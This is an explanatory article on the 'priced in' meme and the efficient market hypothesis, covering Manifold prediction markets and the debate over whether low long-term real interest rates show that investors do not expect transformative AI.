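# "It's priced in": the efficient-market meme and whether markets foresee AI

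## What "priced in" means, in earnest and as a joke

Traders say information is "priced in" when a market price already reflects it. Someone who hears good news about a company and wonders whether to buy its shares will often be told that the news is priced in, meaning that other people heard it first and bought shares, which raised the price. The phrase is shorthand for the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim in financial economics that prices reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by trading on it. It is also an internet joke about a market that knows everything. Since 2023 the phrase has also been part of debates about artificial intelligence, because Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued from low long-term interest rates that investors do not expect AI to transform the world, for good or ill, in the next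 few decades.

A small drug company makes the idea concrete. It awaits a regulator's decision on its only product. With approval a share will be worth $200, and without it $100, and investors put the chance of approval at 80%. Leaving aside interest and any reward for bearing risk, the share should trade at

0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $100 = $180.

At $170 a buyer could expect to make $10 a share on average, so buyers would bid the price up; at $190 sellers would push it down. The share gains $20, or 11%, if approval comes, and loses $80, or 44%, if the regulator refuses. Approval was priced in all along, but the share still moves when it arrives because the price reflected only an 80% chance of it. Investors can also misjudge the probability. If the company's trial was badly run and the true chance was 50%, approval was still priced in at 80%.

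Anyone who knows the $200, the $100 and the price of $180 can also work backwards to find that investors give approval an 80% chance. Reading a forecast off a price always takes a calculation like this, and the result is only as reliable as the two values used with the price.

Wealthsimple's *Priced in*, an explainer from a Canadian broker, uses Tesla as an example. Tesla's shares soared in 2020 and 2021, before it was making much money, because investors expected demand for electric cars to grow. When it later made billions in profit, the shares fell, because investors had already paid for those profits and had hoped for larger ones.

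People find this hard to keep in mind. In *Mental Models of the Stock Market*, Andre, Schirmer and Wohlfart surveyed more than 7,000 people in the United States and Germany about a company whose production costs had fallen. The news was four weeks old, and respondents were asked whether the shares would now earn more than if it had been neutral. According to *Good news, false expectations?* (2026), a summary from ECONtribute, the research cluster behind the study, 74% of German retail investors and 58% of fund managers expected higher returns. Among researchers who study financial markets, 67% expected no effect. The investors thought about the company's future profits and forgot that the share price would be higher too. The survey measured beliefs about returns, not actual returns, so it cannot show that the researchers, who were applying the standard theory of their field, were right.

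### The efficient market hypothesis

In the drug example, the likely small gain and the unlikely large loss cancel because 0.8 × $20 equals 0.2 × $80. The economist Paul Samuelson turned this balance into a theorem in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965). Take a futures contract, such as an agreement to buy wheat on a later date at a price fixed now. Suppose today's futures price is the best available estimate of what wheat will cost on that date, and tomorrow's futures price will be tomorrow's best estimate. If traders could already tell that tomorrow's estimate would be higher, today's would not be the best available. Only news that nobody could foresee is left to move the price, so past price changes don't help predict the next one. Mathematicians call such a sequence of prices a martingale. Good forecasting would therefore produce a jagged, patternless chart,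 even though such a chart can look like the result of traders not knowing what they are doing.

The standard statement of the hypothesis came five years later. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, and then admitted that this definition was too general to test. To give it content, write Φ for the information in question, p for the next price of a share, and E[p | Φ] for the price that someone with that information would expect, allowing for a normal return. The surprise is

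x = p − E[p | Φ],

and in an efficient market the surprise averages zero for anyone who knows only Φ. No trading system built on Φ can then expect to earn more than the normal return.

Fama sorted the evidence by what information Φ includes. In the weak form, Φ includes only past prices, so the drug company's chart doesn't help predict where its shares will go next. The semi-strong form adds whatever is obviously public, such as the published trial results. The strong form includes even private information, such as the unsigned approval letter on an official's desk. Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong one, though he called the hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" that nobody should expect to be literally true. Later evidence is less favorable to the strong form. John Cochrane, in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama,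 Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, notes that share prices usually jump when inside information comes out, which they would have no reason to do if they already fully reflected it.

Testing any of this is difficult because of what economists call the joint hypothesis problem. If the drug company's shares trade at $170 instead of $180, investors may think approval is only 70% likely, or they may think it is 80% likely and want an extra $10 on average for holding something that could lose much of its value overnight. The price alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. As Fama told Joseph Walker in *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, nobody can say that prices reflect all information "unless you take a stance on what the price should be". Every test of efficiency is therefore also a test of some model of risk. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over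 Market Efficiency* illustrates this with the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which a share's expected return depends only on how strongly the share moves with the market as a whole. Researchers have found data that are inconsistent with that model and market efficiency both being true, but they can't tell from the data whether the model is wrong, the market is inefficient, or both.

There is a logical difficulty as well. If prices revealed everything, research would cost money and earn none, because anyone could read its results off the price for free. So nobody would do any. But then prices would reveal nothing, and the first person to do some research would profit handsomely. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, built a model around this circle. The return on a risky asset is

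u = θ + ε,

where a trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε. Traders who do not pay try to infer θ from the price. They only partly succeed, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may mean good news or mere scarcity. Traders go on buying information until those who have paid for it do no better, after the cost, than those who have not. The market settles at what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", with prices just wrong enough to pay for the research that keeps them nearly right. In the case they solve in full, prices become more informative when information is cheaper or better, and when informed traders are less afraid of risk and so place larger bets.

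### The market that knows everything

The joke version ignores all these qualifications. It circulates as a copypasta, a block of text that people paste from one forum to another. Dylan Merideth reproduced it in full in *What was the coolest thing you learned recently?*, a discussion on the technology site Product Hunt, and credited r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum for amateur traders, via Twitter. That copy doesn't name the original author or give a date.

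It begins by telling readers not to ask, because "the answer is yes, it's priced in". If they think Amazon's next earnings will beat the forecasts, that is priced in. So is a drive-through worker's discovery that the burgers contain human flesh, because insiders already know. According to the joke, even the reader's birth was priced in decades ago, when the market valued Standard Oil, then the dominant American oil company, by estimating how many people would one day drive cars and how often. By the end, the joke claims that free will is a myth and that the market has priced in the heat death of the universe. Its purpose is to get newcomers to stop asking whether Apple's share price accounts for sales of its next earphones.

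The burger example is a fair caricature of the strong form of the hypothesis, in which prices reflect even secrets that only a few people hold. The Standard Oil example goes beyond every form, because each concerns information that somebody has, and nobody in Standard Oil's day had any about the reader. Cochrane writes that an efficient market is "not supposed to be clairvoyant". Still, the joke is partly right, because the value of an oil company does depend on how many people will be driving in thirty years. A sensible investor would have estimated population growth, and from it the number of future drivers, without knowing who they would be.

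Users of the forum that spread the joke about an all-knowing market also drove up the prices of GameStop, a video-game retailer, and other "meme stocks". *YOLO, Meme, and EMH*, an article from the investment firm Dimensional, finds it implausible to connect those prices with economic risk. It suggests that buyers wanted to join a social movement, get rich on a lucky pick, or enjoy other people's losses. It then quotes Fama, a consultant to the firm, on whether markets are efficient: "They're not. It's just a model."

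After a crash, people use the phrase to mock those who say it on television. In April 2025 American shares plunged when President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. In *Priced in*, a blog post from the following Monday, Dr. Drang (2025) made fun of commentators who said, after the market had fallen, that it had mostly accounted for the tariffs and only needed to adjust to their size. Trump had campaigned on tariffs for months, but Dr. Drang found little sign of anticipation in the closing values of the S&P 500 share index since October, apart from a three-week fall in late winter that later gains partly reversed. The index even rose on the day of the announcement, which came after trading had closed.

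The commentators could have been right. A share with approval priced in at 80% still falls by 44% on a refusal, and if investors expect moderate tariffs, the market will fall when they get severe ones. Cochrane argues more generally that a crash counts against efficiency only if somebody could have predicted it. But Dr. Drang is also right to complain, because a remark that fits a rising, falling or flat market is uninformative. To be informative, the commentators would have had to state beforehand what size of tariff was priced in and how likely investors thought it was.

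### Play-money prices on Manifold

Forecasting platforms remove some of this vagueness because their prices are probabilities. On the website Manifold, users write questions about the future and bet on the answers in a play currency called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the answer is yes, and a NO share pays one if it is no. When YES costs 0.30 mana, the site displays 30%. People who think that is too low buy YES, which pushes the number up.

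"Priced in" can be a precise claim in the comments on a question of this kind. When one user posts a link to some news as a reason to buy YES, another may reply that it is priced in, meaning that traders have already seen the news, the displayed probability reflects it, and buying now will gain nothing on average. Manifold also has questions about nuclear war and users' love lives, where the same reply is more likely to be shorthand for the copypasta. Too few such comments are documented to estimate how often Manifold's users are serious.

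One test of the serious version is whether prediction markets' probabilities match how often events happen. Manifold Markets' *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* (2023) cites a check by Vincent Luczkow, who grouped markets by their probability halfway through their lives and counted how many resolved yes. The results were close to the ideal, in which one in ten of the markets at 10% resolves yes. This suggests that the probabilities are accurate on average, but it is weak evidence of how much information each price contains. If one in ten questions of some type resolves yes, a site that gave every one of them 10% would pass the test perfectly, even though its prices would not help anyone tell which ones will.

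There are good reasons to expect Manifold to be less efficient than a stock exchange. In 2023, a bet of 300 mana, equivalent to about $3, was enough to make the probability jump in a quiet market. In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, gathering information takes as much effort on Manifold as anywhere else, but the reward is tiny. Long questions also tie up a trader's mana. Suppose a question closes in ten years and stands at 5%, but a careful trader would give it 1%. A NO share costs 0.95 mana and returns 0.99 on average, a gain of about 4% over a decade. Almost any short question offers a better use for the mana, so the trader leaves the 5% uncorrected. These weaknesses do not affect the interest-rate argument, because Chow and colleagues take their evidence from government bonds, not from Manifold or Metaculus, another forecasting site. They estimate that if the market were wrong about AI,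 traders could make $1 trillion from US Treasury bonds alone.

Even so, private information does reach Manifold's prices, as it did in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement's signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 20 May, while it was still secret, a user called Quinesweeper opened three markets on whether another well-recognised letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders who had seen no evidence of one quickly bid the May market down from its opening 50% to 10%. Then a user who worked in AI began buying YES, and so did Quinesweeper.

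CAIS asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and Quinesweeper's attempts to hide this one only drew attention to it. Meanwhile a user called Hyperion, who had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date, told two others, and all three bet heavily on YES. To hide what they were doing, or perhaps to protect CAIS, they started a copypasta in the comments. Other users joined in with memes, and some concluded that people had bid up the price only as a joke. Several of the insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheap shares.

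Jack, one of the site's best forecasters, was 95% sure that someone was trading on inside information, but judged from the pattern of bets that the insiders did not know the date. Jack put the May market at 55%, bet on NO there and on YES for June and July, and lost a sizeable sum. On the last morning the writer Katja Grace, who had signed the statement and heard a rumour about its timing, stayed up refreshing the web page. When the statement appeared, Grace bought YES and raised the price from 59% to 92%, twenty-four minutes before CAIS announced it on Twitter.

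The price absorbed much of the secret as it rose from 10% to 59%, and Manifold Markets reports that several outsiders did infer that a statement was coming. But 59% was too low for an event that some traders knew was hours away. The strong form fails here much as Grossman and Stiglitz would predict. The insiders profited because the price revealed only part of what they knew, and the memes played the role of the random supply in the model by giving everyone else an innocent explanation for a high price. The market also had a small joint hypothesis problem. Some users feared that Quinesweeper, who was new to the site and would decide the result, might buy YES and then declare YES regardless of the facts. Until Manifold promised to correct a false result, the price combined the chance of a statement with the chance of a fraud.

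### Predictable changes of mind

Samuelson's reasoning about prices also applies to one person's opinions. Anyone who expects to change their mind in a known direction should change it now. More precisely, the probability a person gives an event today must equal the average of the probabilities they might give it next month, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Someone who gives an event 20% but expects next year's evidence to raise that to about 50% already has a reason to say 50%.

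The rule concerns the average change, not the most likely direction. An investor who gives the drug an 80% chance of approval will probably be at 100% after the regulator's decision, and can reasonably expect to be proved right. The one-in-five chance of dropping to zero offsets that likely rise.

Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the interest-rate argument with two others, cautions that rational learning, if it is slow, can look like predictable drift. Someone who is learning a coin's bias, and begins by treating every bias as equally likely, will forecast heads with a probability of 50%. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the learner's forecast will on average be 70% after two tosses, 83% after ten and 86% after twenty. Looking back, a critic sees forecasts that were too low and kept rising, and asks why the learner did not go straight to 90%. But the learner did nothing wrong, and could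 not have known at the start whether the forecasts would go up or down. With many such coins, the critic could test whether the learner was rational, because a rational learner's rising and falling forecasts would cancel out. The arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a single case, so a long run of revisions towards an earlier date would not by itself show that forecasters, or the market, had ignored what they knew.

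## The interest-rate argument that markets do not expect transformative AI

No widely traded asset depends on the arrival of transformative AI as directly as the drug company's shares depend on approval, so a forecast of its arrival has to be inferred from a price that the prospect of AI would affect indirectly. Chow and colleagues chose the long-term real interest rate, which is the annual return on lending for a decade or more, minus expected inflation. They set out the argument in *AGI and the EMH* on 10 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

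They consider two outcomes. Aligned AI pursues goals that match human values, and they assume that it would make the economy grow by 30% a year. Unaligned AI pursues other goals, and they assume that it would cause human extinction. The argument has three premises:

1. If investors expected transformative AI in the next few decades, whether aligned or unaligned, long-term real interest rates would be high.
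2. Long-term real interest rates are low.
3. Financial markets make good use of the available information.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that investors do not expect transformative AI soon. Premise 3, a version of the efficient market hypothesis, makes investors' expectations evidence about AI itself. Someone who accepts the first two premises and still expects transformative AI within ten years has to conclude that bond prices are badly wrong and that anyone who knows this could profit.

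### Why either outcome would raise interest rates

Premise 1 rests on the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the rate at which people's consumption will grow, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future. The parameter σ measures how strongly they want to spread their consumption evenly over time, which economists call consumption smoothing.

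The rule describes the point at which a person is indifferent between spending a dollar and lending it. Suppose someone will consume 1 + g times as much next year as this year. In the standard model, an extra dollar is then worth less to them next year, by a factor of (1 + g)^σ. With σ = 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much; with σ = 2, a quarter as much. Discounting reduces its value by a further factor of 1 + ρ. A loan of one dollar brings back 1 + r dollars, so it is just worth making when

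1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^σ,

which for small rates is very close to the Ramsey rule.

Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. If everyone is certain of 2% growth, the real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. If everyone is certain of 30% growth, it is 31%. At the old rate of 3%, people who expected to be 30% richer next year would all want to borrow against their future income to spend more now. Every borrower needs a lender, so the rate would have to rise until people were content to live within their present means. With σ = 2, 30% growth would push the rate to 61%. With σ = 0, when people don't care about smoothing their spending over time, growth would not affect the rate.

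Fear of extinction would raise interest rates through ρ, which includes both impatience and the chance of dying. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and that otherwise your income will stay the same. At an interest rate of zero, you would want to borrow $10, because your expected repayment is only $5. You would be indifferent at 100% interest, when you would owe $20 and expect to repay $10. More generally, if the chance of extinction within the year is p, the break-even rate rises to p/(1 − p), so a 1% risk adds about one percentage point.

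Both routes work by making people less willing to save. Halperin adds in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that companies expecting large profits from AI borrow to build data centres, and that this competition for savings also raises interest rates.

Real interest rates are a clearer signal than share prices because they rise whether markets expect AI to cause extinction or rapid growth. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth would raise companies' profits, so the two prospects pull share prices in opposite directions. Even aligned AI could lower share prices, because a higher interest rate reduces what a future profit is worth today.

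### From AI timelines to an interest rate

Premise 2 was easy to check, because several governments issue inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. The yield on such a bond, the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, is a fairly direct measure of the real interest rate. In the United States, the 30-year real yield averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021, so its buyers agreed to lose purchasing power every year for half a century. None of the real rates that Chow and colleagues collected, going back to 1985, exceeded 5%.

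A rate of 31% would require certainty about when transformative AI will arrive, which nobody has. Chow and colleagues therefore built a model in which it may arrive in any year. They took the probabilities from a 2022 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who compared trends in computing power with estimates of the computing power of the human brain. Her median date was 2040. Smoothed out, her forecast gives a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036, and 4% a year through 2052. In the model, if transformative AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that it is unaligned and everyone dies, and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. Until then, the economy grows by 1.8% a year.

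With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. With Cotra's timelines it gives 5.9%. Other beliefs about timing produce larger or smaller increases:

| What investors believe about transformative AI | Percentage points added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| Cotra's timelines (about 45% by 2043) | 3.1 |
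| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13.0 |

Cotra's timelines add only 3 points, while certainty of 30% growth adds 28, because a 30-year bond is valuable mainly in futures without transformative AI. If AI arrives early, the bond's owner will be either dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. Cotra's yearly probabilities imply about a 37% chance that AI has not arrived after 30 years, so lenders would want roughly 1/0.37, or 2.7, times the repayment they would otherwise accept. Spread over 30 years, that is an extra 3.3 points a year. The model's figure is slightly lower because the payment keeps some of its value if AI arrives late. For the same reason, it hardly matters whether investors expect growth or extinction. Raising the chance that AI is unaligned from 0% to 100% moves the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

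The actual rate of 1.6% was below even the 2.8% that the model gives when AI is impossible. Investors cannot have thought the chance of AI was less than zero, so the model's rates must be too high for some other reason. Chow and colleagues say this is a known fault of such simple models, which leave out, for example, the money people save in case of bad luck. An error of this kind raises both of the model's rates by a similar amount, so it mostly disappears when one subtracts 2.8% from 5.9%. If one compared 5.9% directly with 1.6%, one would be counting 1.2 points of ordinary error as evidence about AI. The gap between the model's two rates implies that if investors had adopted Cotra's timelines at the end of 2022, the real rate should have been about 3 points higher, close to the highest values on record.

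This is a severe test of short timelines, since nothing in the data looks like a rise of 6.5 points, let alone 13. It is much less informative about small probabilities, because investors who gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2043 would be hard to tell apart from investors who had never heard of it. A 10% chance adds half a point, which is less than the model's own error and far less than the two points by which the American 30-year real rate rose during 2022. Chow and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

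### Evidence that growth and interest rates move together

Premise 1 depends on the Ramsey rule holding in real economies as well as in theory. To test this, Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds with the economic growth that followed, using all the data they could find for the United States (from 1999), Britain (from 1985), Australia (from 1995) and Canada (from 1991). Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 years in the four countries, and over the next 15 and 20 years in the United States and Britain, the only two with data for those horizons. If the fitted line is taken "far too seriously", as they put it, the American yield of 1.6% implied growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade.

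Chow and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of their evidence. They ran no formal tests, and the points on their charts are not independent. The growth that followed 2005 and the growth that followed 2006 share nine of their ten years, so the American 10-year data amount to little more than two separate decades. Growth in the four countries also tends to rise and fall together. The correlation doesn't show that expected growth raised interest rates, since populations were also ageing and retirements getting longer. Also, none of these economies grew at anything like 30% a year. Chow and colleagues reply that growth that fast should outweigh other influences, which is plausible but again theoretical.

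A larger set of ordinary bonds from 39 countries, going back to 1954, shows a similar relationship between interest rates and growth when neither is adjusted for inflation. The paper treats this as weaker evidence because inflation alone could produce it.

They found almost no direct evidence for the extinction route. A few papers report that people who thought nuclear war more likely during the Cold War saved less. The better studies concern individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less in a future they do not expect to see, but the findings cannot show how much a shared risk of extinction would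 change a national interest rate.

Other research had found only a weak link between growth and interest rates. *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?*, a San Francisco Fed note, reports that private forecasters had lowered their expectations of long-run growth without changing their long-run forecasts of the real short-term interest rate. If premise 1 reliably described how professional forecasters think, they should have lowered both.

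### The academic versions

By November 2023 the blog post had become a paper, and the main addition was an attempt to answer this kind of evidence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that earlier researchers had measured real interest rates badly. Most had taken the yield on ordinary bonds and subtracted an estimate of expected inflation based on past inflation. They instead use professional forecasters' predictions of inflation, collected over 30 years in 89 countries, and find results similar to those from inflation-linked bonds.

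Chow and colleagues also try to show that growth expectations move interest rates. One method compares changes in forecasters' expectations of long-term growth with changes in real rates. Another uses bursts of valuable patents, which give people a reason to expect faster growth and have little else to do with interest rates. Both methods point to a clear link. Chow and colleagues add that over a year or two, a central bank that sets interest rates too high will slow the economy, so high rates go with low growth. The effect of growth on interest rates dominates only over longer periods, so studies of short-term rates can easily miss it.

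By December 2024 the paper had a new title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and its abstract stated that higher expectations of long-term growth cause higher long-term real rates. The paper, last revised in 2026, finds that medium-term real rates are higher where expected growth is higher, and also where actual growth turns out higher, according to Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026).

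The claims about theory have become more modest. The blog post said that premise 1 follows from "every mainstream economic model". According to Andrews and Farboodi, the appendix to the 2026 version lists several kinds of model in which faster growth need not raise real rates. In one, people compare their consumption with that of others, so they do not feel rich when everyone gets richer together. In another, people are too short-sighted to react to distant growth. The numerical forecasts have also become less prominent. The outline of the 2023 paper has no section that converts AI timelines into interest rates. In the podcast interview *Basil Halperin*, from Justified Posteriors, Halperin declines to convert interest rates into probabilities and calls the argument a "sanity check" on the shortest timelines.

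In the same interview, Halperin stresses that the argument concerns only the extremes of 30% growth and extinction, because people in San Francisco were predicting those outcomes. Seth Benzell, one of the hosts, had first dismissed the post as "so dumb" because he was imagining a world where AI automates 60% of jobs while interest rates stay low. He changed his mind when he learned that such a world would not count as transformative in the paper's sense. This narrow definition makes premise 1 easier to defend, but it also means that AI could cause enormous upheaval while interest rates stay low. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that even 5% growth, which would be astounding for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

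### If the gains go to a few

Consumption smoothing affects only people who expect to become richer. If a small group in Silicon Valley will collect all the gains from AI, everyone else still has reason to save, and interest rates might hardly move. The blog post gives two answers. First, people influence asset prices in proportion to their wealth. A person with a billion dollars to invest counts for as much as ten thousand people with $100,000 each, so if the rich expect to become much richer and stop saving, interest rates will rise whatever everyone else does. Second, the whole economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

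The point about wealth is a good one if the future winners are already rich and know that they will win, but it is much less convincing if nobody knows who the winners will be, a possibility Benzell's co-host Andrey Fradkin raised. Suppose everyone has a one-in-ten chance of becoming ten times as rich next year, otherwise stays the same, and cannot insure against losing. Average income will rise by 90%. If people shared the gains equally, the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 and no discounting would give an interest rate of 90%. Without sharing, nine people in ten will value next year's dollar as much as today's, and the tenth will value it a tenth as much. The average is 0.91, which gives an interest rate of only about 10%. If the losers' incomes also halve, say because AI has taken their jobs, the average value of next year's dollar rises to 1.81. Average income still grows by 45%, but people want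 to save so much that the real interest rate falls far below zero.

These figures are deliberately crude, but they show that growth in the total does not by itself determine what happens to interest rates, and that the post's second answer depends heavily on assumptions about how gains would spread. A disaster that left survivors poor would have the same effect as the halved incomes, and Chow and colleagues accept that such risks probably lower real rates. Premise 1 is most likely to hold if the only possible outcomes are that everyone gets rich or everyone dies. Andrews and Farboodi describe several later models in which good news about AI lowers interest rates, in some cases because the gains are unequal.

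### If growth is not one thing

A different objection would apply even if everyone shared equally in the gains. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a January 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog Tyler Cowen co-writes, quotes Nicholas Decker's complaint that "economic growth" is not really one thing, since people can get more of the goods they already have or get better and entirely new ones. Televisions have become both cheaper and much better. If goods keep their prices but improve greatly, Decker argues, a dollar will buy more satisfaction in the future than it does now. People would then want to save more, so falling interest rates could be a sign that advanced AI is coming.

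If a television becomes twice as good, statisticians try to count it as two. When they succeed, they record the improvement as growth in consumption and a fall in prices. The Ramsey rule applies to this adjusted growth as to any other, so better televisions alone would still raise the real interest rate.

New goods complicate the argument. Someone who already has everything they want from today's shops has little use for another dollar. But if they expect to be able to buy an extra twenty years of healthy life in 2045, at a high price, they have a strong reason to save, however rich they will be by then. Official growth figures are a poor guide to such changes. The economist Philip Trammell explains that growth in real consumption is an average of individual goods' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending. A good that did not exist last year has no growth rate, so its arrival is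 not counted, however much it improves people's lives. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

Chow and colleagues do not dispute the logic. Their 2023 paper discusses models with new goods, and the 2026 appendix lists a growing variety of goods among the exceptions. It is unclear how far AI would create things worth saving for rather than make existing things so plentiful that nobody needs to save. Cheap new goods would not have the effect Decker describes, because people could buy them without saving first.

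The objection does not affect the extinction route, because new goods are of no use to people who have died. So the argument is as strong as before for someone who thinks AI will almost certainly be unaligned. But with Cotra's timelines and a 15% chance that AI is unaligned, the chance of extinction within 30 years is only about 9%. If aligned AI left the value of future money unchanged, that risk would add about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year real rate. Nearly all of the model's 3-percentage-point rise therefore depends on the assumption that aligned AI would make an extra dollar worth much less.

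## Whether investors could profit from foreseeing transformative AI

Premise 3 requires well-informed traders who also expect to profit from trading on what they know, since a price reflects their knowledge only if they trade on it. Buyers would bid the drug company's shares up from $170 because they expect to collect their profit soon, when the regulator decides. Someone sure that transformative AI will arrive within ten years needs a bet that pays off in a similar way, and many critics of the interest-rate argument doubt that one exists.

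### Betting on higher rates, or borrowing

Chow and colleagues recommend two things to anyone who thinks the bond market is wrong. One is to bet that long-term real interest rates will rise. Existing bonds lose value when rates rise, by an amount that depends on their duration. A bond with a duration of 20 years loses about 20% for each percentage point. Cotra's timelines imply a rise of about three points, so a fund of long-term inflation-linked Treasuries with that duration would lose about 60%. An investor can profit from the fall by short selling the fund, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later for less. Some funds do the short selling for their customers. One that triples the bet, using ordinary Treasuries with a duration of 18 years, would return 3 × 3 × 18 = 162%.

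The 60% figure is too high because the duration rule is accurate only for small changes in yield. If the yield on a single payment due in 20 years rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, its price falls to (1.016/1.046)^20, or 0.56, of its original value, a loss of 44%. Chow and colleagues acknowledge omitting this correction.

Chow and colleagues use the same rule to estimate how much money is at stake. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries with an average duration of four years, so a rise of three percentage points in interest rates would reduce their value by 12%, or $2.04 trillion. Bonds with more than ten years to run account for 55% of the holdings' sensitivity to rates. If only long-term rates rise, the loss is about $1.1 trillion, which Chow and colleagues round down to $1 trillion. Bondholders would lose this amount, but short sellers could collect only part of it, since their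 own selling would push prices down before they had sold very much.

The bet is also risky. If rates fell by one percentage point before they rose, the triple fund would lose more than half its value, and many investors would have to give up before the rise came. Even so, at least one prominent believer, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, has made a bet of this kind and has written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

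The other course is to borrow now and spend the money. People who expect extinction or great riches sooner than lenders do will find today's interest rate too low, as in the example of the $10 loan. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists could borrow to fund AI safety research, and call this "impatient philanthropy". The name reverses Trammell's "patient philanthropy", in which donors who care about the distant future as much as the present let their money earn interest for a long time before giving it away. Unlike a short seller, a borrower benefits even if no other investor ever changes their mind, because the borrower has already had the use of the money.

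However, borrowing on a large scale is hard. Few lenders will make a large, unsecured twenty-year loan, especially if they know the borrower's plan. A foundation can get much the same result by spending its endowment faster.

### Bets that nobody lives to collect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, objected in the comments that even someone who knew for certain that everyone would be dead in 2030 could not directly profit from it. Shorting bonds pays only if other investors come to expect the same thing while there is still time to spend the winnings, and Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He imagined that in the last week, the shrewdest bond traders would start their holidays early and spend their savings with their families, but still not bet on doom, because they would be fired if they were wrong and would not live to benefit if they were right.

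Yudkowsky argues that prices anticipate events because traders expect a day when everyone will agree about what happened. For example, people who buy a drug company's shares early profit when the regulator approves the drug. Extinction has no such day, so low interest rates may show only that investors do not expect most people to come to believe that extinction is imminent, which is a much weaker claim than that investors do not expect extinction. Markets could more easily anticipate an asteroid, Yudkowsky writes, because people could at least agree that it was coming.

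Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answer that it requires AI to take over almost overnight and a great deal of scepticism about the market's ability to correct itself. They add that borrowing would be worthwhile in any case. Yudkowsky denies that the objection requires much scepticism. He thinks that even if the danger grew slowly enough for some traders to see it, the rest of the world would be very unlikely to agree with them two years before the end.

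The short sellers might not need general agreement about extinction to profit, though. If AI made the economy grow much faster for a few years before it became lethal, the growth would raise interest rates and the short sellers would make money. Yudkowsky's objection is convincing mainly to someone who expects economic life to stay fairly normal until the end.

### Capital tied up until it no longer matters

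A reply on the EA Forum from April 2023, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, extends the objection to the case of rapid growth. Its author, the user Jakob, imagines a machine that will pay out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. By then the owner will be either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters, so nobody should pay anything for the machine on the last day. Anyone buying it the day before would know that they could not resell it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present. Jakob argues that a bet on short timelines is like this machine, so a believer would do better to spend the money.

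When believers spend more and save less, they raise interest rates, but the effect is tiny unless there are a great many of them. World saving is between a quarter and a third of income, or at least $25 trillion a year. If a million believers each saved $20,000 less, it would fall by less than 0.1%. Jakob estimates that tens of millions of people would have to change their habits before rates moved. If that is right, interest rates reflect the opinions of well-off American and European savers more than the judgement of the best-informed investors.

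Some bets against a price pay off even if the price never moves. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, a 2025 podcast, Halperin describes an investor who knows that General Motors will have a very profitable year, buys its shares and collects the dividends. That investor gets paid even if nobody else ever agrees. Someone who shorts a 30-year bond, by contrast, gains little until interest rates go up. The objection therefore applies to some bets and not others, so one possible reply, that it would rule out every bet against a price, is wrong.

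A better answer is that the machine is a poor model of rapid growth, which would make people rich over years rather than overnight. If growth were 30% a year, people would be 1.3 times as rich after one year, and in the standard model with σ = 1 an extra dollar would still be worth 77% as much to them as before. It would lose more than nine-tenths of its value only after about ten years, when they would be 14 times as rich. But long-term rates would jump as soon as investors recognised what was happening, so the short sellers could collect their winnings while the money was still valuable to them.

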